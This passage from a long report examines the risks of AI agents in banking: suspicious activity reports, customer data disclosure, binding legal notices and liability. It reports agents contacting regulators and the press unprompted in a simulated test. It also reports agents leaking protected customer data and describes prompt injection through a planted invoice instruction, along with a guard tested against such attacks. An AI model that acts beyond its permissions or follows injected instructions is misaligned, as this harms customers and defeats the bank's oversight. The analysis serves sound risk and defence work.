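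What cheap drafting will do to these volumes is a prediction. A simple calculation shows why they might rise. Suppose a bank files whenever

q × L > c

where q is the chance that the case involves a real crime, L is the bank's expected loss if it fails to report one, and c is the cost of preparing a report. If L is $20,000 and a report takes $200 of an analyst's time, the bank files whenever q is above 1%. If an agent cuts the cost to $20, the bank files above 0.1%. The time it takes to write a report has acted as a small version of the fee Takáts proposed, and the agent removes most of it.

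That calculation leaves out the customer's interests. If the bank also had to count $500 of harm for each innocent person it reported, it would file only when the probability of guilt was above about 3.4% with an analyst drafting the report, or 2.5% with an agent. Cheap drafting would then make much less difference. All these figures are invented, but they suggest that the main problem is that legal immunity spares the bank from paying for the harm to customers.

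Agents could also reduce the number of reports. The same agent that drafts a narrative in a minute could check the stall owner's past takings, ask her about the transfer and find the sale of the flat. The net effect depends on whether the bank uses the time saved to investigate cases or to file more reports. Judging analysts by the number of narratives they produce would encourage more filing.

Regulators are trying to weaken the incentive to file defensively. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk activity. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect every illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in July, under which it would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster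 still described these as proposals in late October, and according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, they wouldn't change the SAR requirements themselves. Large fines also continue. In August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services, a broker, $125 million for wilful violations of the main US anti-money-laundering law. Such fines may still make compliance officers reluctant to leave a doubtful case unreported.

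### An agent that can't file

In a worked example from Hsu and colleagues, a financial-crime agent reviews retail alerts about structuring and the rapid movement of funds, then recommends what to do about each one. An analyst must approve before anyone settles the case, and the agent does not file reports.

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Read case data, query transaction history, look up policy and guidance on crime patterns, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome |
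| Prohibited | File anything with the authorities, close or otherwise settle a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or any third party, pass customer data outside the case |
| Controls | Analyst approval before any outcome, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Conditions it must pass | No attempt to settle a case, file or contact a customer. No fabricated facts in a narrative. Reliable recognition of cases outside its scope. Verified handling of customer data |
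| Outside its scope | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, crime patterns or controls |

Hsu and colleagues label this an illustration. They didn't test such an agent or report that a bank runs one, so the example shows how a bank could write down limits for an agent but gives no evidence that the agent would keep to them.

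They call the ban on fabricated facts a hard floor, which means that good average performance can't make up for a failure. The ban would catch the invented sentence about the stall owner, provided the test compared each statement in the narrative with the records, but it wouldn't catch an agent that wrote only true sentences and left out the message about the flat. A bank would need another test for that, perhaps one that places an innocent explanation in the case file and checks that it reaches the reviewer.

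The ban on closing cases in Hsu and colleagues' example is also stricter than it may look. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) ranks anti-money-laundering agents by authority, from retrieving evidence, to recommending an outcome, to closing or escalating a case with approval, to monitoring and acting alone. Most of the time savings would come from letting an agent close the thousands of obviously harmless alerts, which the ban prevents. An analyst who must approve every closure will also be tempted to approve them without reading the cases.

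Bank results so far concern the earlier stages. HSBC said in 2023 that a machine-learning system from Google Cloud had found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous system, while cutting alerts by about 60%. HSBC measured this itself, and Google Cloud publicised it. The system scores customers for risk and doesn't write narratives. The result is encouraging, but a bank can count only the suspicious cases that somebody found, and fewer alerts are an improvement only if the missing ones were harmless. For narratives, the number of false or missing facts left after review would be a much better measure of success than minutes saved.

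### Agents that report without being asked

An agent with no tool for filing reports may still be able to email the authorities if its bank has given it email. In its May 2025 system card for the model Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic described a test in which the model was an assistant at a simulated drug company. The model could send messages, and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. When it found evidence that the company had falsified clinical-trial data, it wrote to US regulators and a news organisation without being told to. Anthropic said the model would often take such steps when it had this kind of access, strong encouragement to take initiative and evidence of serious wrongdoing.

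Agrawal and colleagues tested the behaviour more broadly in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They staged misconduct in a range of workplaces and gave agents from several developers an ordinary task. Agents from some model families reported the misconduct to outsiders much more often than agents from others. Telling an agent to act morally made it substantially more likely to report. Agents reported less often when the task was more complex, or when extra tools and a detailed workflow gave them something else to do about their concerns.

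These were simulations with planted evidence, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Developers have since replaced the 2025 models, so the old rates can't be assumed to apply to current ones. Still, an agent that investigates financial crime works from case files full of apparent wrongdoing, and some instructions to "be vigilant" resemble the prompts that raised the rates.

An unrequested report to the police may be lawful, but it would still cause problems. The US immunity covers voluntary disclosures to government agencies by a bank and its employees or agents, but "agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts on the bank's behalf, and it's uncertain how a court would treat software that acted against instructions. The immunity doesn't cover an email to a newspaper, which would also expose the customer's data. The workflow result suggests giving the agent an easy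 way to escalate a concern to a named person and leaving out any tool that can send messages outside the bank.

### Britain's permission system

British banks report to the National Crime Agency (NCA). The duty to report has no minimum amount, and reports are due as soon as practicable, with no 30-day allowance. Staff pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who decides whether to file and can be prosecuted for failing to.

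A British report can also stop a payment. If a bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it can ask the NCA for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the payment stays blocked for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend this. Telling the customer why can be an offence. A mistaken report can therefore make a customer lose a house purchase within a fortnight, whereas one filed in the US may have no visible effect for years.

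Jayesh Shah, a customer, sued HSBC after it delayed his transfers in 2006 and 2007 to seek the authorities' consent. He claimed losses of more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that HSBC had to prove at trial that it had really suspected him, and in 2012 the High Court found that its nominated officer had. A suspicion only has to be more than fanciful, but the case depended on whether the officer had actually held one. If an agent wrote the report and the officer approved it as one of 200 that afternoon, a bank might struggle to show that the officer had formed any view of the customer.

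### Other filings

Correction works better for reports of plain facts. A currency transaction report tells FinCEN that a customer deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. If an agent enters $15,000 instead of $51,000, the bank can file an amended report with the right figure, and the original report did not accuse the customer of wrongdoing. FinCEN's *Filing Information* directs banks to submit a help ticket for duplicate reports.

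Mistakes in sanctions reporting are harder to undo because the report accompanies a block on the customer's money. A US bank that blocks property under sanctions must tell the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) within ten business days. If an agent blocks a payment because the recipient has the same name as someone on the sanctions list, amending the report won't release the money, since the bank generally needs OFAC's authorisation for that. The checking therefore has to happen before the payment is blocked. *Provable Authority* notes that it can involve tracing who owns a company as well as ruling out false matches.

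Regulatory returns carry a different risk, because errors in them mainly harm the bank and those who rely on its accounts. American banks file quarterly call reports on their finances, which regulators publish. A bank can replace wrong figures in the public database by submitting a corrected report, but analysts may already have used them. Senior officers and directors also attest that the report is correct, so a bank that lets an agent submit it alone puts their names to figures they may never have seen.

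## Disclosing customer data

Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner, moves to another town and asks her bank to keep her new address secret. The bank's AI agent updates the address on her current account but not on her mortgage, which has a separate address field. Two days later another program prints a letter confirming her new address and posts it to the old one, where her former partner opens it.

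Staff at Charnwood Borough Council in England made much the same mistake without an AI agent. They wrote to a domestic abuse victim about her new address, but sent the letter to the home she had shared with her ex-partner, who read it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), reprimanded the council. It blamed an unclear process for updating addresses and a lack of refresher training, and said the mistake could have put the woman in real danger.

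### Why deletion doesn't help

The bank can correct the mortgage record immediately, delete its copy of the letter and persuade the former partner to return his, but he will still know where she lives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberately delivering content to an outsider as irreversible, even if a backup exists or the sender can delete the stored message.

When a change to a record also sends out a notification, they rate the change by whether someone can reverse the record. An address update would then count as easy to undo, even if it triggers the letter that reveals the address. They acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. Until that guidance exists, a bank should rate the letter as well as the update.

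A bank can sometimes make disclosed data useless to a thief, for example by replacing an account number. After a customer complained that a Starling Bank employee had posted her personal details online, the bank offered her a new account with new details, a protective entry in the Cifas fraud database and £1,000, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6039508*. But customers can't change their date of birth, and they can change their home address only by moving.

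Compensation also does little to repair the harm. In 2019 a Barclays customer, Miss D, moved with her children to escape a violent ex-partner. A branch employee who was said to be his friend appears to have looked up her new address and given it to him. The ex-partner resumed stalking and threatening her, and she felt unable to stay in her home for long periods. Barclays first offered £500. In *DRN-3606186*, the Financial Ombudsman Service awarded £5,000, at the upper end of its usual range, but nothing for her lost jobs, rent arrears or hotel bills. In the review calculation used earlier, the repairable share of the harm, f, would be close to zero.

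### A reply to the wrong person

Sending data to the wrong recipient is a common mistake. Almost half of the 6,521 breach reports that Ireland's data protection regulator received in 2025 involved it, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

NatWest posted a customer's personal data to her old address, where her ex-partner was living. The customer, Mrs A, had made a subject access request, which asks an organisation for all the data it holds about a person. Her ex-partner read what she had told the bank about their domestic problems and, she said, withdrew a verbal promise to leave her the house. In *DRN-3720368*, the Financial Ombudsman Service awarded £3,000 for this and for a phone call in which he had overheard her new address. It refused to add the legal costs of recovering the house, because nobody could know what he would otherwise have done.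 An AI agent could make the same mistake by copying the address from the wrong record, and the reply to a subject access request may contain more personal data than any other letter the bank sends.

An agent can also open the wrong customer's file. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 simulated retail tasks. The agents' lookup tool returned only the match that came first in the store's records. When that was the other customer, agents changed the wrong person's records and leaked that person's data. With a street address check added, agents completed about as many tasks as they did when there was only one matching customer. Banks can usually use account numbers, but a caller may not know theirs, and a street check won't distinguish a father and son who share a name and a house.

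The harder case is a caller who lies about their identity. In the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a caller proves their identity by giving any two of their date of birth, email, phone number and address. A customer's former partner probably knows the customer's date of birth and email. After passing the check, he could ask the agent to confirm which address it has on file.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents at a fictional bank. Under the bank's policy, the agent must not reveal even a card's status until the caller correctly gives the card's last four digits, a name, and either an address or a phone number. But someone who used to share the cardholder's shopping account might have all of these details.

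Human staff have also given customer data to impostors. Callers who already had some customer information posed as customers of Permanent TSB, an Irish bank, and got its contact centre to change account details and reveal more. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) found that staff hadn't followed the proper security procedures in any of the three incidents. An agent that never skipped a step would probably have done better, but it would not stop a former partner who can answer every security question correctly.

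### Too much for the right person

Virgin Money had a legitimate reason to write to Mr R, who held a mortgage jointly with his estranged wife. In August 2023 she changed her correspondence address by phone, and the bank had told her it would keep the address confidential. Two days later it wrote to both borrowers to confirm both addresses, which disclosed hers to Mr R. Checking the recipient would not have caught the mistake, because it was in the letter's contents.

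An investigator first suggested £2,000 in compensation. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4953487* reduced that to £250 because call recordings suggested that Mr R had already known where she lived. The ombudsman also declined to award anything for what Mr R might do in future. That is a reasonable rule for compensation, but much of the harm in revealing an address is the danger that follows, which is another reason not to use awards to measure risk.

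Sending someone a document they have a right to see can still harm someone else. A woman who suspected financial abuse asked HSBC for old statements from the joint account she held with her estranged husband. HSBC posted them to the home where he still lived, and he learned that she was looking into their finances. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5877055* held that this wasn't a data breach, because the statements were his too, but it approved £500 for her distress.

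Agents add to this problem because they often read more than they should repeat. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund request from a customer who passes the identity check. The agent's lookup also returns her internal risk level, a watchlist flag and staff notes, which the company's policy forbids it to share. The model recognises the rule in its reasoning, but only an instruction keeps those details out of the reply. The same is true of an agent that can read a suspicious activity report. Removing the fields from the lookup would be safer.

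*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents share more information than a task requires. It tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated email, calendars, documents and other applications. No task required revealing protected information. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background check.

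The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst in 94.4%. These figures overstate the rate in ordinary work because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to invite leaks, for instance by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, though they never asked for the protected information itself. Language models also made most of the judgements about what counted as inappropriate, although they had to reach the same judgement under three different attitudes to privacy.

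The differences between types of data are more useful to a bank:

| Type of information | Average leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Credit card details | 17.1% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

Agents were much better at protecting data that looks secret than data that looks ordinary, such as a home address. An address is dangerous only when sent to the wrong recipient, and a filter that removes card numbers from outgoing messages would let it through. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks in which an agent leaked data at least once rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, and a bank's agent may do the same task thousands of times.

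### Data read in one step and sent in a later one

A bank agent routinely reads customer files and sends emails. A rule applied to each tool call separately may allow both actions even when the email contains a customer's file. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so, disclosing that number, a bank account number and medical details.

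An outsider can use prompt injection to make an agent disclose customer data. This means planting text that the model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. For example, a fraudster might send the bank an invoice containing a hidden instruction to email the customer's details to a "verification team". The agent reads the instruction while processing the invoice and may follow it several steps later.

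Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard against disclosing customer data. Once the agent has read any data, the guard classes every call that could send data outside as irreversible, so the agent has to stop for approval, unless every destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi tested it on 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all with one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without rerunning the agent, they applied several approval rules to the recorded calls and counted where each rule would have required a person's approval. The attacker's goal was achieved in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions, and in 29 of those 47 they could tie the success to a particular action.

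| Approval rule | Attack actions it would have stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard covered all 29 attack actions with only nine more approval requests than the read/write rule. The last row of the table shows that the whole gain came from treating web retrieval as a possible leak. An agent opens a web page by sending its address to an outside server, and an attacker can get the agent to write customer data into that address. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a tool that fetches web pages, but it is not evidence that the guard would beat the simpler rule for a bank agent without web access.

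Nine extra approval requests also seem like a small increase partly because the read/write rule already triggered so many, about 1.6 per harmless run. Approval fatigue could cancel the benefit, since a reviewer who approved everything would have let all 29 attacks through. Nobody approved or refused anything in the replay, and Waghmare and Sufi did not measure harm in live use.

In a bank, the guard's effect would depend largely on the approved list. A customer service agent has to read someone's data before almost every reply, so with an empty list, as in the replay, almost every reply would wait for a reviewer. The bank would probably add each customer's addresses on file. The letter to the woman's old home would then go out without review, because that address is still in the mortgage record. The guard is better suited to stopping data from going to strangers.

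### What the bank must do afterwards

British and American rules both require a bank to assess a disclosure and sometimes to report it, but they differ over what counts. The ICO's *Personal data breaches* sets out the duties under the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law. The American rules here come from guidance that the federal bank regulators issued in 2005 and a later rule on computer incidents.

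| | UK | US federal bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | If the breach is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | If someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, or an incident materially disrupts the bank |
| Deadline for that report | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware, where feasible | As soon as possible for customer information, and 36 hours for a disruptive incident |
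| Tell the customer | Without undue delay, if the risk to her is high | As soon as possible, if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
| A home address on its own | Covered | Generally not covered |

The American guidance defines sensitive information mainly as a name, address or phone number combined with something like a Social Security or account number, or as details that would give someone access to an account. It was written with identity theft in mind. A US bank that revealed only the woman's new address might have no duty under these rules to tell her, although it should. Most state breach laws also focus on identifiers like Social Security and account numbers.

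In *Assessing and reporting breaches*, the ICO expects a British bank to judge how likely and severe the harm is, and to report on time even if some facts are missing. If the bank decides not to report, it must document its reasons. The ICO's *Reporting processes* still gives the 72-hour limit now that Britain's 2025 changes to data law are in force. The EU's GDPR sets the same limit, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it to 96 hours and to require reports only for high-risk breaches.

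As with the deadline for a SAR, a bank and its regulator could disagree over whether the 72 hours begin when an agent logs the mistake or when an employee reads the log. Over a long weekend, that difference could use up all 72 hours. In *Inquiry into Permanent TSB (PTSB)* (2026), the Data Protection Commission fined the bank €27,500 for reporting late, on top of €250,000 for its poor security.

Neither the warning nor the report to the regulator makes the address secret again, but the warning matters far more to the woman in the example. If the bank phones her the same day, she can call the police or stay somewhere else before her former partner arrives. If it posts the warning to the address on the mortgage, he will read that too.

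### Is read-only access safe?

In autumn 2026 several large American banks had to decide what their customers' AI agents could do. Some customers had given their passwords to assistants such as Meta's Muse, which could then log in and act as the customer. On 13 October JPMorgan announced it wouldn't allow this. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab took a similar position within days, according to the National Law Review. Wells Fargo instead wrote new terms, effective 24 November, under which customers use agents at their own risk. Citi, Citizens and PNC also changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

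The banks that blocked AI agents from logging in generally still let them read account data. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), an agent can still see a JPMorgan customer's balances through a connector such as Plaid but can't send money or pay bills. Schwab is building a connection with similar limits. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cites an Axios report that many banks had approved read-only access or were moving towards it.

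These policies treat read-only access as the safe tier. It does stop an agent from emptying an account, changing an address or closing the account, even if a fraudster plants instructions for the agent to read. But it doesn't control what happens to the data afterwards. Suppose the woman's old budgeting app, which her former partner can still open, has read-only access to her account. He could work out roughly where she lives from her purchases at a supermarket, a pharmacy and a nursery, without any letter from the bank.

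The banks' choice is also only weak evidence that reading does little harm, because they have a commercial reason to worry more about payments. An economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay interest. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports his estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks had security concerns too, although the October reports didn't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

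A bank that applied this ranking to its own agents could underestimate them. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banking agents against fraudsters, distinguishes an agent that answers questions from one that can change an email address, reset a PIN or move money. The consequences differ, but an agent would give the former partner the woman's address by answering a question. "Read-only" normally describes an agent's access to the bank's records, so a read-only agent can still disclose what it reads when it replies by phone, chat or email.

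Read-only access also tends to be broad, since a read changes nothing and seldom needs approval. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measures how much agents read beyond what a task requires, such as an unrelated staff roster next to the file they needed, or records from outside the relevant dates. An unnecessary read may do no harm at the time, but it leaves data in the session that the agent can leak later.

The danger of a read-only agent depends on how much data it can read and where it can send it. If an agent can only look up one customer's balance and show it to a bank employee, it can disclose little, and to nobody outside the bank. But an agent that can search every customer's file and email anyone could reveal thousands of addresses in an afternoon without changing any bank records.

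## Sending notices that change legal rights

Suppose a homeowner in New York has missed two mortgage payments, and her bank asks an AI agent to send her a reminder. The agent picks the wrong template and sends a letter demanding the whole $240,000 balance at once. No money moves, and the loan system still shows two missed payments. But if the bank has already given her the warning that her contract requires, the letter may end her right to repay in monthly instalments. It may also start the six-year period the bank has to sue for foreclosure.

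The letter is a binding notice, and account closure notices and data breach notifications can have legal effects too. An agent can send any of these with just a tool for sending messages or submitting forms.

### When a message takes effect

The moment at which a notice binds determines how long the bank has to stop it. Contracts and statutes can set their own rules, but these are common patterns:

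| Takes effect on | Example | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | A default notice under a standard US mortgage contract, which counts as given once the lender posts it by first-class mail | Before the letter goes out |
| Receipt | An offer of a loan, or the withdrawal of one | Before it arrives |
| Recording | A filing that gives up the bank's claim on collateral | Before the registry accepts it |
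| Reliance | An informal promise that a customer may skip a payment | Before the customer acts on it |

Email and chat remove most of the time between sending and receipt. A clerk who mails the wrong offer can phone the customer to withdraw it before the letter arrives, but an agent's email arrives in seconds.

A notice can take effect before the recipient knows about it. In *Freedom Mtge. Corp. v Engel*, a decision of New York's highest court, Chief Judge DiFiore (2021) recalled a 1932 case about acceleration, the lender's demand for early repayment of the whole loan. The demand took effect when the lender filed its lawsuit, before anyone had delivered the papers to the borrower. In a 1905 case, the court held that a lender's demand became irrevocable only after the borrower had acted on it by taking out a new mortgage.

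A notice sent through the wrong channel can be ineffective. The US federal law that gives electronic records the same standing as paper doesn't cover notices of default, acceleration or foreclosure on someone's main home. A bank whose agent emails such a notice may wrongly believe it has given notice.

### "The software sent it"

People who have authority to act for a bank bind it by their actions. Actual authority is permission the bank gives through words or conduct that would lead the person to believe it agrees. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can see. If a bank privately tells a branch manager never to waive fees and she waives one anyway, the waiver can still bind the bank, because customers reasonably expect managers to have that power and don't know about the instruction.

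An AI agent's instructions are just as private. A bank might tell its chat assistant never to agree to a payment holiday, but a customer who receives a clear "yes" under the bank's logo can't see that rule.

The standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. This hardly helps the bank, because people are responsible for what they do with their tools. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. That law lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with a company's software, but gives the company no matching right when its own software makes the mistake.

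The bank still has defences. Few people could reasonably believe that a chat assistant had the power to forgive a $240,000 mortgage, and many loan contracts allow changes only in a signed document.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise, though it comes from outside banking. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt claimed the reduction, Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot gave.

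The tribunal called Air Canada's argument remarkable because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal person. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case has limited weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada supplied little evidence about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on), so it didn't decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract.

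Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled similarly in a case about a business-information website. The site's software had matched a public notice to the wrong company and reported that this company was about to be struck off for lack of assets. The court held the operator responsible, even though no person had been involved, because it had chosen to publish automatically. The false report resembles the wrong credit bureau entries described earlier, although the case didn't concern a chatbot.

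### How a mistaken form released a $1.5 billion loan's security

The fullest account of a binding notice sent by mistake does not involve AI. A US lender with a claim on a borrower's equipment files a public form called a UCC-1 to protect the claim against the borrower's other creditors. A second form, the UCC-3, can end that protection. It identifies the earlier filing by number and has no field for the size of the loan.

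JPMorgan acted for the lenders on two unrelated loans to General Motors. The first, from 2001, was for about $300 million and was secured on twelve properties. The second, from 2006, was for about $1.5 billion and was secured on equipment and fixtures at 42 sites. JPMorgan had made 28 filings for the larger loan, and the most important was a Delaware form numbered 6416808 4.

*In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, describes how the error happened. In September 2008 GM prepared to repay the older loan and asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, for the paperwork. A partner gave the work to an associate, who asked a paralegal to search for filings against GM in Delaware. The paralegal, who didn't know the deal or the purpose of the search, found three forms. Two belonged to the older loan, but the third, number 6416808 4,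 did not. The associate didn't notice the difference, and the firm drafted a UCC-3 for each.

Some of the lenders later gave a more damaging account, which they never had to prove. In *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP*, Judge Hamilton (2017) summarised their allegations that the paralegal had reused an old search to save money, and that a second paralegal then spotted the mistake and told the associate, who ignored it.

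Mayer Brown sent the closing checklist and draft forms to JPMorgan and its lawyers, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. The JPMorgan managing director who received them had signed the documents for the $1.5 billion loan. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied "Nice job on the documents" and asked only for a change in how they described JPMorgan. The same lawyer then signed an agreement that listed all three filings by number. On 30 October 2008 GM repaid the roughly $150 million it still owed on the older loan, and all three terminations went to the Delaware registry.

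Nobody noticed until GM went bankrupt the following June. JPMorgan then told the committee representing GM's unsecured creditors, who stood to gain if the $1.5 billion loan had lost its security. GM repaid the loan in full in July 2009, but the committee kept the right to challenge the payment and sued that month.

JPMorgan argued that it had authorised releasing only the older loan's security, so the third filing had no effect. The bankruptcy court agreed. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether a lender must intend to end the particular claim listed on the form or need only approve the filing.

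Delaware's judges held that approval is enough. Other parties are entitled to assume that a lender means what it plainly states in an authorised filing, according to Justia's *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Motors Liquidation Co. v. JP Morgan*. The judges also feared that lenders would have little reason to check their filings if they could escape the consequences of mistakes. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that a lender is "the master of its own termination statement", according to the courtroom video service CVN (2014).

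The Second Circuit then only had to decide whether JPMorgan had approved this filing. It held that Mayer Brown had actual authority because JPMorgan and its lawyers had reviewed the form without catching the error, knew that Mayer Brown would file it and raised no objection.

An AI agent could do the paralegal's search in seconds, and might compare each filing with the loan agreement, which nobody did successfully in 2008. But it could also produce the same list of three. If a bank officer approved that list, the bank would be in JPMorgan's position. If nobody approved it, the bank could argue that its agent had exceeded its instructions. That argument would be stronger than JPMorgan's, but the other side would reply that the bank had given the agent its filing credentials, and the GM ruling doesn't settle which side should win.

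The case also shows that reviewers at four organisations can all miss a serious error in a document. It can't show how often this happens, because errors that reviewers catch don't lead to court opinions.

### Ten years to settle it

The 2015 ruling left part of the loan secured. The main lien had gone, but liens on fixtures under 26 other filings survived (*Motors Liquidation Company Avoidance Action Trust v. JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York). The parties then spent years arguing over which pieces of factory equipment counted as fixtures.

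The court held a trial in 2017 over 40 representative assets. It found that most of them, including robots and conveyor belts, were fixtures that a lien still covered, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *JPMorgan Scores Partial Win in $1.5 Billion GM Bankruptcy Dispute*. The lenders later lost a similar argument over 7,801 items in the asset ledger for GM's Shreveport plant because Louisiana defines fixtures differently.

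In the 2019 settlement, the lenders' side paid about $231.0 million and became entitled to about $68.5 million back as unsecured creditors, according to a filing by the Motors Liquidation Company GUC Trust (2019). The net cost was about $162.5 million, or 11% of the loan, excluding a decade of legal fees. JPMorgan, Simpson Thacher and the investors were parties to the settlement, but the court documents didn't disclose what each paid, according to the Reuters article *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles* (Hals, 2019).

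Much of the risk fell on the hundreds of investors who owned the loan and had no part in the mistake. They included pension funds in Oakland and Montgomery, which said they first learned of the error from court papers they received in 2015. The funds' lawsuit against Mayer Brown failed because the firm had worked for GM and owed them no duty of care. Hamilton thought it was easy to see why they might have claims against JPMorgan or its lawyers instead.

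### A demand that starts a clock

The homeowner's letter could harm the bank more slowly. In New York, a lender has six years from when it accelerates a loan to sue for foreclosure on the whole debt. If that time runs out, the owner can ask a court to remove the mortgage from the property.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a letter starts the six-year limit for foreclosing. In 2008 a lender warned a borrower named Juan Vargas that it "will accelerate" his loan if he didn't pay about $8,000 within 32 days. Vargas later argued that this letter had started the six years, which would have run out before he sued in 2016 to cancel his $308,000 mortgage. Judge DiFiore rejected the argument because acceleration requires an "unequivocal overt act", and the letter only described something the lender might do later. She wanted lenders to be able to warn borrowers without accidentally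 accelerating their loans. An agent that changed "will accelerate" to "have accelerated" to make the letter clearer could remove that protection.

The same 2021 decision made acceleration fairly easy to undo. If a lender accelerated a loan by suing and then voluntarily dropped the lawsuit, the borrower could go back to paying in instalments unless the lender said otherwise at the time. A later demand would start a new six-year period.

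New York's legislature overturned this with the Foreclosure Abuse Prevention Act of December 2022, which aimed to stop lenders from resetting the clock, according to Kelley Kronenberg (2025). Suppose an agent sends the homeowner's file to the bank's foreclosure lawyers by mistake, and they sue in March 2027. The bank had meant to negotiate, so it drops the lawsuit in May. Talks drag on without any payment, and the bank sues again in April 2033:

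| | Under the 2021 decision | Under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of dropping the first lawsuit | Cancels the acceleration | Leaves the clock running |
| Deadline for a new lawsuit | Six years after the next acceleration | March 2033 |
| The April 2033 lawsuit | In time | Too late |

The Act also prevents a lender from restarting the time limit on its own in other ways once its right to sue has arisen, so withdrawing a clear demand letter probably wouldn't restart it either. The homeowner could restart it by signing a written promise to pay the debt, but she has little reason to do so if the bank's time to sue is about to run out.

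A lawsuit based on faulty paperwork may still start the time limit for suing over a loan. In one of the 2021 appeals, Wells Fargo had filed lawsuits over a borrower's original loan although the parties had since changed its terms. The court held that these lawsuits hadn't accelerated the modified loan, so the bank's later claim was still in time. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Court of Appeals Finds Foreclosure Abuse Prevention Act Constitutional* (2025) explains that under the Act, a lender generally can't argue that its earlier lawsuit failed to accelerate the debt. The main exception is where a court expressly ruled at the time that it had failed. An agent that attaches the wrong version of a loan agreement could therefore start the time limit with a lawsuit that is useless to the bank.

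In November 2025 New York's highest court applied the Act to cases that began long before 2022, according to Goodwin's *New York's Highest Court Says FAPA Applies Retroactively* (2025). One case concerned a foreclosure lawsuit from 2007, so the lender's time to foreclose had run out in 2013.

Lawyers at McCarter & English (2025) called these rulings narrow and thought they left much of the Act open to constitutional challenge. Lenders have since lost two more arguments. A New York appeals court held in February 2026 that applying the Act to old cases doesn't unlawfully take lenders' property, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Retroactive Application of the Foreclosure Abuse Protection Act (FAPA) Does Not Violate* (2026). The Second Circuit reached the same result in May and blamed the lender's loss on the lender's "own inaction", according to inversecondemnation's *Contracts Clause*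 (2026). Other challenges may remain, but a bank would be unwise to rely on them.

In 2021, New York law let a bank reverse an acceleration by dropping the lawsuit. Less than two years later, it no longer did, even for lawsuits already dropped. Many other states still let lenders withdraw an acceleration, so an agent working across the country can't apply the same rule in every state.

### Reasons for refusing credit

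A bank can also break the law by giving the wrong reason in a refusal letter. Suppose a bank turns down a man's loan application because he has been in his job for only four months. The agent that writes the letter sees the refusal but not the reason, and fills in a common one, "too much existing debt". The man uses $3,000 of his savings to pay off a credit card, applies again and receives another refusal.

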